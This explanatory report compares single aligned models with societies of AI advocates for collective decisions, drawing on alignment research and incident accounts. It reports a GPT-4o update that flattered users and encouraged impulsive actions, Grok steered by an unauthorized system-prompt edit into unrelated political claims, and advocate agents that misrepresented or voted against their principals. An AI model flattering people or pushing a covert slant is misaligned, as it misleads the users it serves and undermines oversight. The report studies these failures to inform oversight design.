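# Oversight and accountability when many AI advocates replace one aligned model

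## What does it mean to replace one aligned model with a society of agents?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. People want different things, though, so a system that serves a town, a company or a country has to handle their disagreements. One approach is to train a single model to balance everyone's preferences and let it make the decision. Another is to give each person or group its own AI agent and let the agents argue, bargain or vote until they reach a decision. Such an agent is called an *advocate*, and the person or group it represents is its *principal*.

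*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that most work on "pluralistic alignment", meaning alignment with people whose values differ, tries to make one AI represent diverse views better. Interest in using AI advocates instead is growing now that language models can interview a person and then argue that person's case.

### One reward model for many people

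Developers usually fit a language model to people's wishes by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then fit a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The method assumes that all the choices reflect one true scoring plus some noise, so if two people choose differently because they want different things, the fitting step treats the difference as noise.

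*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough evenly sampled comparisons, this pooling produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they care. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

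In an invented example, 80% of users are well off, the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student, and everyone else loses 1 point to irritation. Keeping the information gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but the comparisons run four to one against it. The pooled data don't record who made each choice, so nobody inspecting the finished reward model could tell whose view had lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that people giving feedback can gain by misreporting their preferences, so this weakness is not unique to advocates.

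A model trained on one reward serves minorities worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences diverge from everyone else's and as its share of the population shrinks. They also trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on one reward for a majority that wanted positive movie reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. The model wrote very positive text and ignored length.

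In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply a weaker standard, which is whether the trained model satisfies people well on average. They describe the reward model as fitted to a "mythical" user who stands in for the whole population. Their measure, distortion, is the best average satisfaction any model could reach divided by the average a method reaches, in the worst case, so 1 is perfect. It depends on β, a number for how reliably people pick the option they like better. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99 times in 100. Even then, if each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.5 on some population. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum for any method, and far higher when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally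 does. These worst-case results don't predict what happens in an ordinary population.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes 1,500 people's short descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. This is weak evidence that people disagree, since a person who leaves a value out of a 40-word answer may still hold it. The direct conflicts are better evidence. Among the 15% who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

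Language models express a much narrower range of values than people do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared the choices of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the side of secular values and self-expression, a range that covered 41% of the human preference scores. The models seem able to express other values. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represent diverse values, the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

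All this counts heavily against the standard training recipe, but less against single models as such. To fix the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues learn several reward models and then train one language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. The method that reaches Gölz and colleagues' floor also produces one model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public deliberate over the principles a model learns, produced a model with lower bias on nine social dimensions and no loss on standard benchmarks.

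*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that fair alignment with many stakeholders in a single system is impossible. It cites limits from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones. The best known is Arrow's theorem, which shows that a rule must make one person a dictator if it turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimity, and ranks two options only by how people rank those two. But the theorem applies just as much to advocates who vote on behalf of stakeholders as to a single model that balances their preferences. Both need an *aggregation rule* to get from many wills to one decision, as Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. The choice of rule can change the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an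 example of 23 voters ranking three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners.

Representing people separately still involves aggregation, so the better argument for it is that it changes where aggregation happens and who can see it. Each person's wishes remain identifiable as theirs until the decision, and they can correct the advocate that speaks for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also object on principle that aggregated preferences may not track what is valuable or acceptable. They would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that the affected people have negotiated for its role. Their proposal is broader than personal advocates, since a shared tool could follow such standards too.

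### One decision under three designs

Nine households must choose how much of a possible $10 million to spend on a flood wall. Their ideal amounts, in millions, are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The mean is 4.44 and the median, the middle value, is 4. If each household prefers amounts closer to its ideal, $4 million beats any other amount in a head-to-head majority vote. It beats $5 million, for example, by five votes to four. The vote doesn't record how bad the result is in the eyes of the households that wanted $8 million and $9 million.

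In the *single-model design*, every household tells one model what it wants, or the model has already learned the town's preferences in training. The model then gives a figure, say $4.2 million, that is neither the mean nor the median, along with some reasons. The reasons may describe how the model reached the figure, but nothing guarantees that they do.

In a *society of agents*, nine advocates each interview one household and then deal with one another. Any of the 36 pairs may exchange messages. Perhaps the advocates for 5, 6, 8 and 9 win over the advocate for 4 by promising to keep construction traffic off its street, and $5 million passes with five votes. That outcome came from the interaction rather than from any single agent, and with another speaking order or voting rule the town might have built a different wall.

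The *hybrid design* keeps the advocates and adds a *mediator*, an AI system that represents no single household and drafts a proposal. The advocates object, the mediator redrafts, and the households or their advocates approve the result. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes AI that assists or facilitates a group from AI that represents one of its members; a hybrid uses both. Other designs can fall between these, and *Plurals* (2024), a software package for simulating deliberations, lets researchers vary the agents, the moderator and the flow of information separately.

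| Design | What a person can inspect | Where a person can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | The households' statements, the figure, the written reasons | Change the training or instructions; reject the figure |
| Society of agents | Each interview, each advocate's instructions, the messages, the votes | Correct one's own advocate; stop the talks; change the voting rule; reject the result |
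| Hybrid | The same records, plus every draft and the mediator's instructions | The same points, plus objecting to a draft or replacing the mediator |

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) tested a roughly similar budget decision with 746 people in the United States. Each participant went through three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget. In another, a hybrid in this report's sense, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a group, while a neutral agent redrafted the budget after each round. In the third, participants joined the group discussion themselves. Average satisfaction was 6.1 out of 10 for the single model, 6.9 for the agents and 7.6 for direct discussion. Participants rated the procedures with agents and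 direct discussion about equally fair, and both fairer than the single-model procedure.

That is decent evidence that people like having a representative, but weaker evidence about outcomes, because the other members of every group were AI personas and no participant lost money or a flood wall to a real neighbor. The researchers also note that changes in the group's decisions are hard to detect with such a simple task.

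*Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI representatives that deliberate for their users, suggests that a single model might be better at writing a collective statement that policymakers can act on. Among the ten methods it compared, asking a single model to be specific produced the most actionable statement, but the representatives did not recognize that statement as theirs. The judges were the AI representatives, and their users might have judged the statements differently.

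### Fidelity, oversight and accountability

An advocate's usefulness depends on its *fidelity*, which is how closely its actions match what its principal wants. The amount an advocate agrees to is a poor guide to its fidelity. For example, the advocate for the household that wants $9 million would be faithful if it accepted $5 million because the household had said it would settle for that to get the wall started this year. It would not be faithful if it accepted the same amount because its underlying model tends to agree with whoever spoke last.

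Oversight is what people can do about a system while it runs. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it as the capacity to monitor, interpret and, when required, intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places the overseer outside the normal chain of decision, prepared and able to step in, and does not count an official who merely approves whatever the system produces. Several people may share the work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an operator might watch individual outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers study behavior over time.

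*Accountability* means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, bear its consequences and repair the harm. Oversight and accountability are connected, although one can exist without the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires, for meaningful control, that someone can trace a system's behavior to a human who understood it and could influence it.

Ooki DAO, an example from outside AI, gave its members some real power to correct a shared system, but nobody answered for the system in court. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members hold digital tokens and vote on the software they run together. Holders of the Ooki token could vote on certain upgrades, according to *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023). In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC),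 the US derivatives regulator, sued the organization, and nobody responded on its behalf. *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, by the law firm Kramer Levin, explains that it was hard to say who could speak for the whole group, and that any holder who came forward would have become a target for the entire judgment. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* quotes a CFTC official as saying the founders had wanted to run a trading platform "without legal accountability".

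In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute and liable for violating it, as Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports. The regulator now had a legally liable party, but it won by default, and no member had explained anything. By contrast, a town council that adopts whatever figure one model gives will answer to voters for the flood wall, even if no one on the council can explain how the model weighed the nine households.

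### The objections, and the worry on the other side

There are four objections to giving the town nine advocates. Responsibility may be spread across so many households, developers and operators that no one is held accountable for a bad wall. An auditor would have to reconstruct the decision from many agents' exchanges instead of examining one system. Advocates may exaggerate what their households want, or collude at the expense of people the process should serve. Each extra agent or channel between agents also enlarges the *attack surface*, the set of points where an outsider can influence the result.

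The worry that counts against all four is that one model is a *single point of failure*. If it is faulty or someone captures it, it fails all nine households at once.

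## What can go wrong when everyone depends on one model?

A provider can change what a model does for all its users in several ways. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The *system prompt*, written instructions that the provider puts before every conversation, steers the model without changing those weights. Software around the model controls how much of a conversation it receives and how long it works on an answer. The provider can also switch the model off, sometimes because a government orders it to. Between April 2025 and June 2026, something went wrong with each of these, and the developers published accounts of what happened.

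### A bad training update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is probably an upper limit on how many people the update reached, since it was live for only a few days.

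OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

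The tests before launch didn't stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had seemed to like the new version. A town could make the same mistake if it judged its flood-wall model by how pleased each household was with the conversation.

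The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

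Training can also spread a fault from one group of users to everyone else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, while training the model for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Mentions of these creatures then rose in answers without the Nerdy setting by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's answers mentioning goblins were included in its later training data, which reinforced the habit.

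Goblins are harmless, but the way they spread matters to anyone who hopes to serve different groups through separate settings in one model. Training the model for people who chose one setting changed its replies to people who hadn't. A slight political slant could presumably spread the same way, and it would be much harder to spot.

### A changed instruction

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited its system prompt. Grok then started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's code review.

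None of these accounts gives the number of people who saw the replies. X had 600 million active users that March by Musk's count (PYMNTS, *xAI Buys X for $45 Billion; Creates GenAI-Powered Content Platform*), but most of them probably saw none of the replies. The volume of replies is a better guide. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected a sample of 452,045 Grok replies posted between March 7 and May 28, 2025, or about 5,400 a day. Even a few hours at that rate comes to around a thousand replies. The real total was higher because this was only a sample, although not every reply went wrong. The same edit would reach more people now. Chowdhry's *SpaceX* cites a company filing that put Grok's monthly users at about 117 million in March 2026.

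Users noticed quickly because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behavior stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the behavior late on Thursday.

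Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that it appeared far more often than intended. If she was right, a more careful edit would have changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, and readers might have taken them for Grok's ordinary output. Only incidents that somebody notices become known, so the known ones probably make faults in a shared model look easier to detect than they are.

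Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025), in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, warn that tools meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous. A system prompt lets a company steer its model toward good behavior, but it works just as well for any other purpose. xAI blamed an employee for the change to Grok's system prompt, as it had in February over an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An owner or an intruder with an employee's password could have made the same change. In the flood-wall town, one added line telling the model to prefer cheap projects would lower the figure for all nine households, and none would have a different answer to compare it with.

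### Faults in the software and orders from outside

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words. In one later evaluation, this instruction lowered performance by 3%.

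Anthropic doesn't say how many people the changes affected, but it does explain why finding them took so long. Each change affected a different set of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. A fault with a central source can therefore look to users like isolated problems. The company's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and the memory bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of testing.

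On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company thought the method was minor and disagreed with the order, but it complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

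Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), whose script queried it about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. General access returned on July 1. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a town that relied on Fable could have switched to one of them, though a substitute may share Fable's errors.

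### Whose feedback sets the standard

In all these incidents, users could compare the model with an earlier, better version. They can't do that when a bias has been there from the start, so a model can serve one group badly for years without causing an incident. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to fix this. The same person can also be affected by several mismatches at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style, who gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects.

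*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how much the choice of raters matters. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to gender-related prompts. Participants scored each answer on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who saw the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

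The researchers then trained separate versions of seven small language models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal against conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal feedback |
| White against Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White feedback |
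| Female against male | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with female feedback |

These differences are small, between 3 and 5 percentage points, but they were consistent across the seven models. They show that the mix of raters shapes the finished model, so whoever recruits the raters has some control over everyone's answers. Ali and colleagues trained the groups' models separately, so the results don't show which group would have the most influence if all of them trained one model together.

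GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it may apply its own standard of emotional awareness. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites earlier evidence that the opinions language models express are closer to those of liberal, educated, Western people. If that is true of GPT-4o-mini, some of the apparent advantage of liberal feedback may just be agreement between the judge and the raters.

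Members of each group also disagreed with one another about toxicity. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Giving conservatives their own model would still leave many of them with a model that judges toxicity differently than they do.

The study's largest effects came from how the researchers combined conflicting ratings. Compared with the untuned model, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating for each answer by 0.229, training on the majority vote by 0.158, and training only on answers where all raters agreed by 0.039. Majority voting and averaging both leave less data to train on because they turn several ratings into one, so the majority vote probably did worse because it discards the minority's ratings, which the average still reflects. A developer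 could therefore recover much of the lost reduction by averaging the ratings instead, and still train only one model.

### One place to look and one place to repair

The same incidents also show that a single model has advantages for oversight. One is that it can be judged against a published standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out, so critics could hold the company to its own rules instead of arguing about taste. The rule didn't help before launch because no test enforced it. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and when everyone uses the same model, a single new test protects every user.

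A published standard helps only if it matches what is running. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and require review of every change, and it set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a line in the system prompt. Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

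Central records also make it easier to find a cause. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It then compared training answers with and without the creatures, and found that the Nerdy reward favored the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI could do this because it held the traffic, the rewards and the training data together. An outside auditor would have needed its permission to do any of it.

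The provider can then make one repair for everybody, though the time this takes varies a great deal:

| Fault | Repair | Time in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Restore the previous version | About 5 days |
| Political replies from Grok | Not described in detail | Some hours |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | Restore the old default | 34 days |
| Memory bug in Claude Code | Correct the software | 15 days |
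| Word limits in Claude Code | Delete the instruction | 4 days |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Retire the personality, remove the reward, filter the training data | About 4 months, then a return in GPT-5.5 |

Much of the delay came before the repair, as when Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the memory bug. Once found, faults in instructions or software are quick to undo, and so is a bad update if the provider has kept the previous version. A habit that has entered the training data lasts longer. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress them.

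Bias towards one group is also a training fault, but with a single model, the developer can at least try to correct it in one place. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes selecting or weighting raters' feedback before the usual training begins, so that the feedback represents the population. If nine households had advocates from nine companies, each company would have to make its own correction.

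Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the flattery spread to ChatGPT's users within two days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update in about a day. OpenAI wanted to withdraw it, but an operator that had slanted its model on purpose could use the same control to keep the slant in place. The nine households could then do little except stop using the model.

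## How well have AI advocates represented real people?

Giving each of nine households an advocate helps them only if the advocates know what the households want. Between December 2025 and mid-2026, three trials gave real people AI agents that acted for them. Habermolt, a public website, has agents write opinions and joint statements on their users' behalf. A class at Stanford built agents to predict students' votes on shareholder proposals, then let the agents bargain in a mock legislature. Anthropic had agents buy and sell its employees' belongings.

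Only the Stanford test compared the agents' choices with choices people had already made for themselves. The evidence from the other two is indirect, and consists mostly of how alike the agents' opinions were, how often users corrected them, and how people felt about the deals afterwards.

### Opinions written from memory

A new user of Habermolt starts by chatting with an agent, which saves what it learns about the user's values to a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory, and the user may not hear about it until later. Users can also send the agent into a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic first. Some users connect their own agent, which may run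 on a different model. *Habermolt*, the paper about the site, reports that 159 agents had taken part and that the site held 2,404 opinions from 140 deliberations.

The researchers had no separate record of what users thought about each topic, so they measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and equals 1 when the summaries point in the same direction. The opinions should be more alike if the underlying model is supplying the view than if the agents are drawing on different people.

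Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that case had what the researchers call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold for that was 200 characters, which is only two or three sentences.

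Switching models doesn't seem to help. Agents that users had connected from outside, presumably running on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Longer memories didn't help either, and the opinions based on them were very slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15). The researchers suspect that agents express the model's view of a topic instead of using what they know about their users.

That is plausible, but the comparison is lopsided, with 766 opinions written from memory and only 33 based on interviews. Users also chose when to be interviewed, so they may have picked topics they had unusual views on. Similar opinions can also be accurate. If nine advocates all open by calling flood protection essential, it may be because all nine households think so.

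An interview can introduce errors of its own. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a reflection on building the site, Low and Duys give the example of a deliberation about banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans toward a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Either opinion would count as interview-based and sound like the parent.

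### One statement for the whole group

After writing its opinion, an agent can read everyone else's and propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins, and if none does, the method compares chains of victories. The site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next revise theirs. The paper counts exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, so many of these default placements may never have been revised.

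The researchers compared this procedure with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models that had written none of the statements, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. For representativeness, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion and compared each statement with a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. The score is the share of agents for whom the method's statement won, leaving out cases where the judge changed its verdict when the order changed. For actionability, the judges used a scale from 1, a bare principle, to 5, a drafted policy. Six of the ten methods are enough to see the pattern:

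| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted by another rule | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes, told to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model writes, baseline | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 options, agents rank them | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |
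| Each agent writes from its own user's opinion, agents rank | 0.20, 0.37 | 1.8, 1.5 |

Both judges rated the site's own method the most representative and the single model told to be specific the most actionable. The two goals conflict. For example, nine households could all accept a statement that the town should take flooding seriously, but some of them would reject one that named a sum and a deadline. Low and Duys describe their process as a kind of popularity contest that rewards bland statements. The ranking prompt tells agents to put vague statements low, but the winners still averaged about 2 or less for actionability.

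The judge models differed sharply on whether the specific statement represented people. GPT-5.4-mini chose it over the baseline for 26% of agents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 87%. The paper's conclusion that agents don't recognize the statement as theirs depends heavily on GPT-5.4-mini's results.

Ranking by agents isn't enough to make a statement representative either, because two of the methods that used it scored well below the baseline. The site's statements also had the advantage of coming from weeks of activity rather than a single round, and the agents writing them were prompted to look for common ground. The comparison covers only ten deliberations and the methods differ in several ways, so it can't separate the effects of these causes.

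### Corrections that few users make

Users can edit anything their agent has produced, and the site recomputes the group's result at once. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys think this is because people don't bother to check an agent when the deliberation won't change anything, not because the other 83 read their agents' opinions and agreed with them. The site sends each user a weekly email about the agent's action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them, but getting people to return has been at least as hard as representing them.

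The few corrections are the only place where users described what their agents got wrong. In 12 exchanges, users asked their agents to rewrite an opinion. Some softened a claim, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the text. The site's instructions probably caused some of these problems. They tell the agent to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and never present both sides, so even when a user's view is qualified, the agent is told to leave out the qualifications. About half of these exchanges followed an email that pointed users to the riskiest opinions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

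Asking for a rewrite didn't always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Users abandoned 3 of the 12 exchanges without saving anything, and they substantially edited the agent's draft by hand in 2 of the 9 they saved.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory and so its later opinions, but earlier opinions on similar topics stay as they were unless the user finds and fixes each one. This takes more work if the agent has done a lot for the user. The site also can't distinguish corrections of mistakes from changes of mind.

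Low and Duys warn that if people never come back to their AI advocate, it stops representing them and reflects the company that built its model. If nine neglected advocates run on the same model, their votes could amount to one vote counted nine times.

### The voting test at Stanford

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Mayhew and Fleming (2026) describe a simpler, more direct test. Before class, thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student talked to an agent about how they vote. Software saved the student's answers from this conversation to a file and put the whole file into the agent's instructions. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time, with no further training.

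On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. Two agents got all ten votes right. Hall and colleagues put the odds of that at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had voted by coin flip.

The probability of getting ten votes right by flipping a coin is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least two of thirty coin-flippers would do so is about 1 in 2,450. The published figure of 1 in 4,600 fits a test of 22 agents, so perhaps not every student's agent took part. But the class as a whole did better than chance, so coin-flipping is the wrong baseline for judging its two best agents. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, each would have a 0.62¹⁰, or 0.84%, chance of a perfect score, and thirty agents would produce about 0.25 perfect scores on average. Two or more perfect scores would occur in roughly one class out of 38, which is still unusual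 but far more likely than 1 in 4,600.

It also assumes that all the agents were equally good, which is unlikely. If six of them had an 85% chance of getting each vote right and the other 24 had about a 56% chance, the average would still be 62%. But the expected number of perfect scores would be about 1.3, so two would not be surprising.

So the two successful agents may well have been better than the rest, but their interviews are only one possible reason. One student answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to topics she had already covered, and asked for ten that the agent predicted she would find hard. The other told his agent to argue with his answers and make him defend them. Hall and colleagues think this sort of pressure is a promising way to train an agent. It might be, but they chose the two methods after seeing the scores. Some students are also easier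 to predict than others. An agent would need only a short interview to predict the votes of someone who supports every environmental proposal and opposes everything else.

Other students tried different methods. One answered only five questions but explained at length which rules to apply, where they stopped applying and what evidence to use. Another asked the agent how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. It said he preferred transparency to restrictions, which he had never stated but thought exactly right. A third had Claude write her a personal constitution based on the newsletters she read. The article doesn't give their scores, so it is unclear whether an agent that impresses its principal in conversation also votes as the principal would.

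The 62% is hard to interpret because two comparisons are missing. The first is with an agent that skips the interview. If students had voted yes 62% of the time, an agent that always voted yes would have done equally well. The second is with the students' own answers a week later. Hall and colleagues admit that on many issues they and their students weren't sure what they thought, and that Claude sometimes seemed to be doing the thinking for them. If students would have changed some of their answers, even a perfect advocate would have missed some votes, and part of the 38% would not be due to agent error.

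### The same agents in a legislature

The following week, the class put its agents into a mock legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make speeches, vote, and pay other agents to change their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced it. Students could watch the public debate and their own agent's private reasoning, but they couldn't step in.

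One agent did rather well by selling its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spending the tokens on the other two. The student said this trade matched what he wanted better than any other part of the session. Nobody had told the agent to trade votes this way, and Hall and colleagues say it may have been a fluke.

Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences. She watched it happen with its private log open and still couldn't work out why. A third student's agent switched sides, for no clear reason, on the proposal she cared about most. She wondered whether it had given in to pressure from the other agents because she hadn't told it enough about how strongly she held her views.

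Many agents also paid for votes they already had. In the flood-wall town, where $4 million beats $5 million by five votes to four, an advocate who wants $5 million needs to win over one of the five. Paying the advocate for the household that wants $9 million gains nothing, because that advocate already prefers $5 million to $4 million. The Stanford agents often made payments like this, which may mean they didn't understand whose vote mattered.

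The voting test measured only whether an agent knew its student's answer to each separate question. To bargain, an agent also has to know which positions its student would trade, for what, and which they would never give up. Hall and colleagues say that almost none of the agents had learned this. A household could accurately tell its advocate that it wants $6 million and still get a bad deal because it never mentioned that it would accept $4 million if the trees by the river were kept.

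This was a single session with an arbitrary set of rules. The tokens had no value outside the session, so wasting them did no real harm. If agents were bargaining over something of value, they might be more careful, but they might also do more damage.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for real money on behalf of 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without consulting anyone.

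Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market counted, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. The market that counted was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

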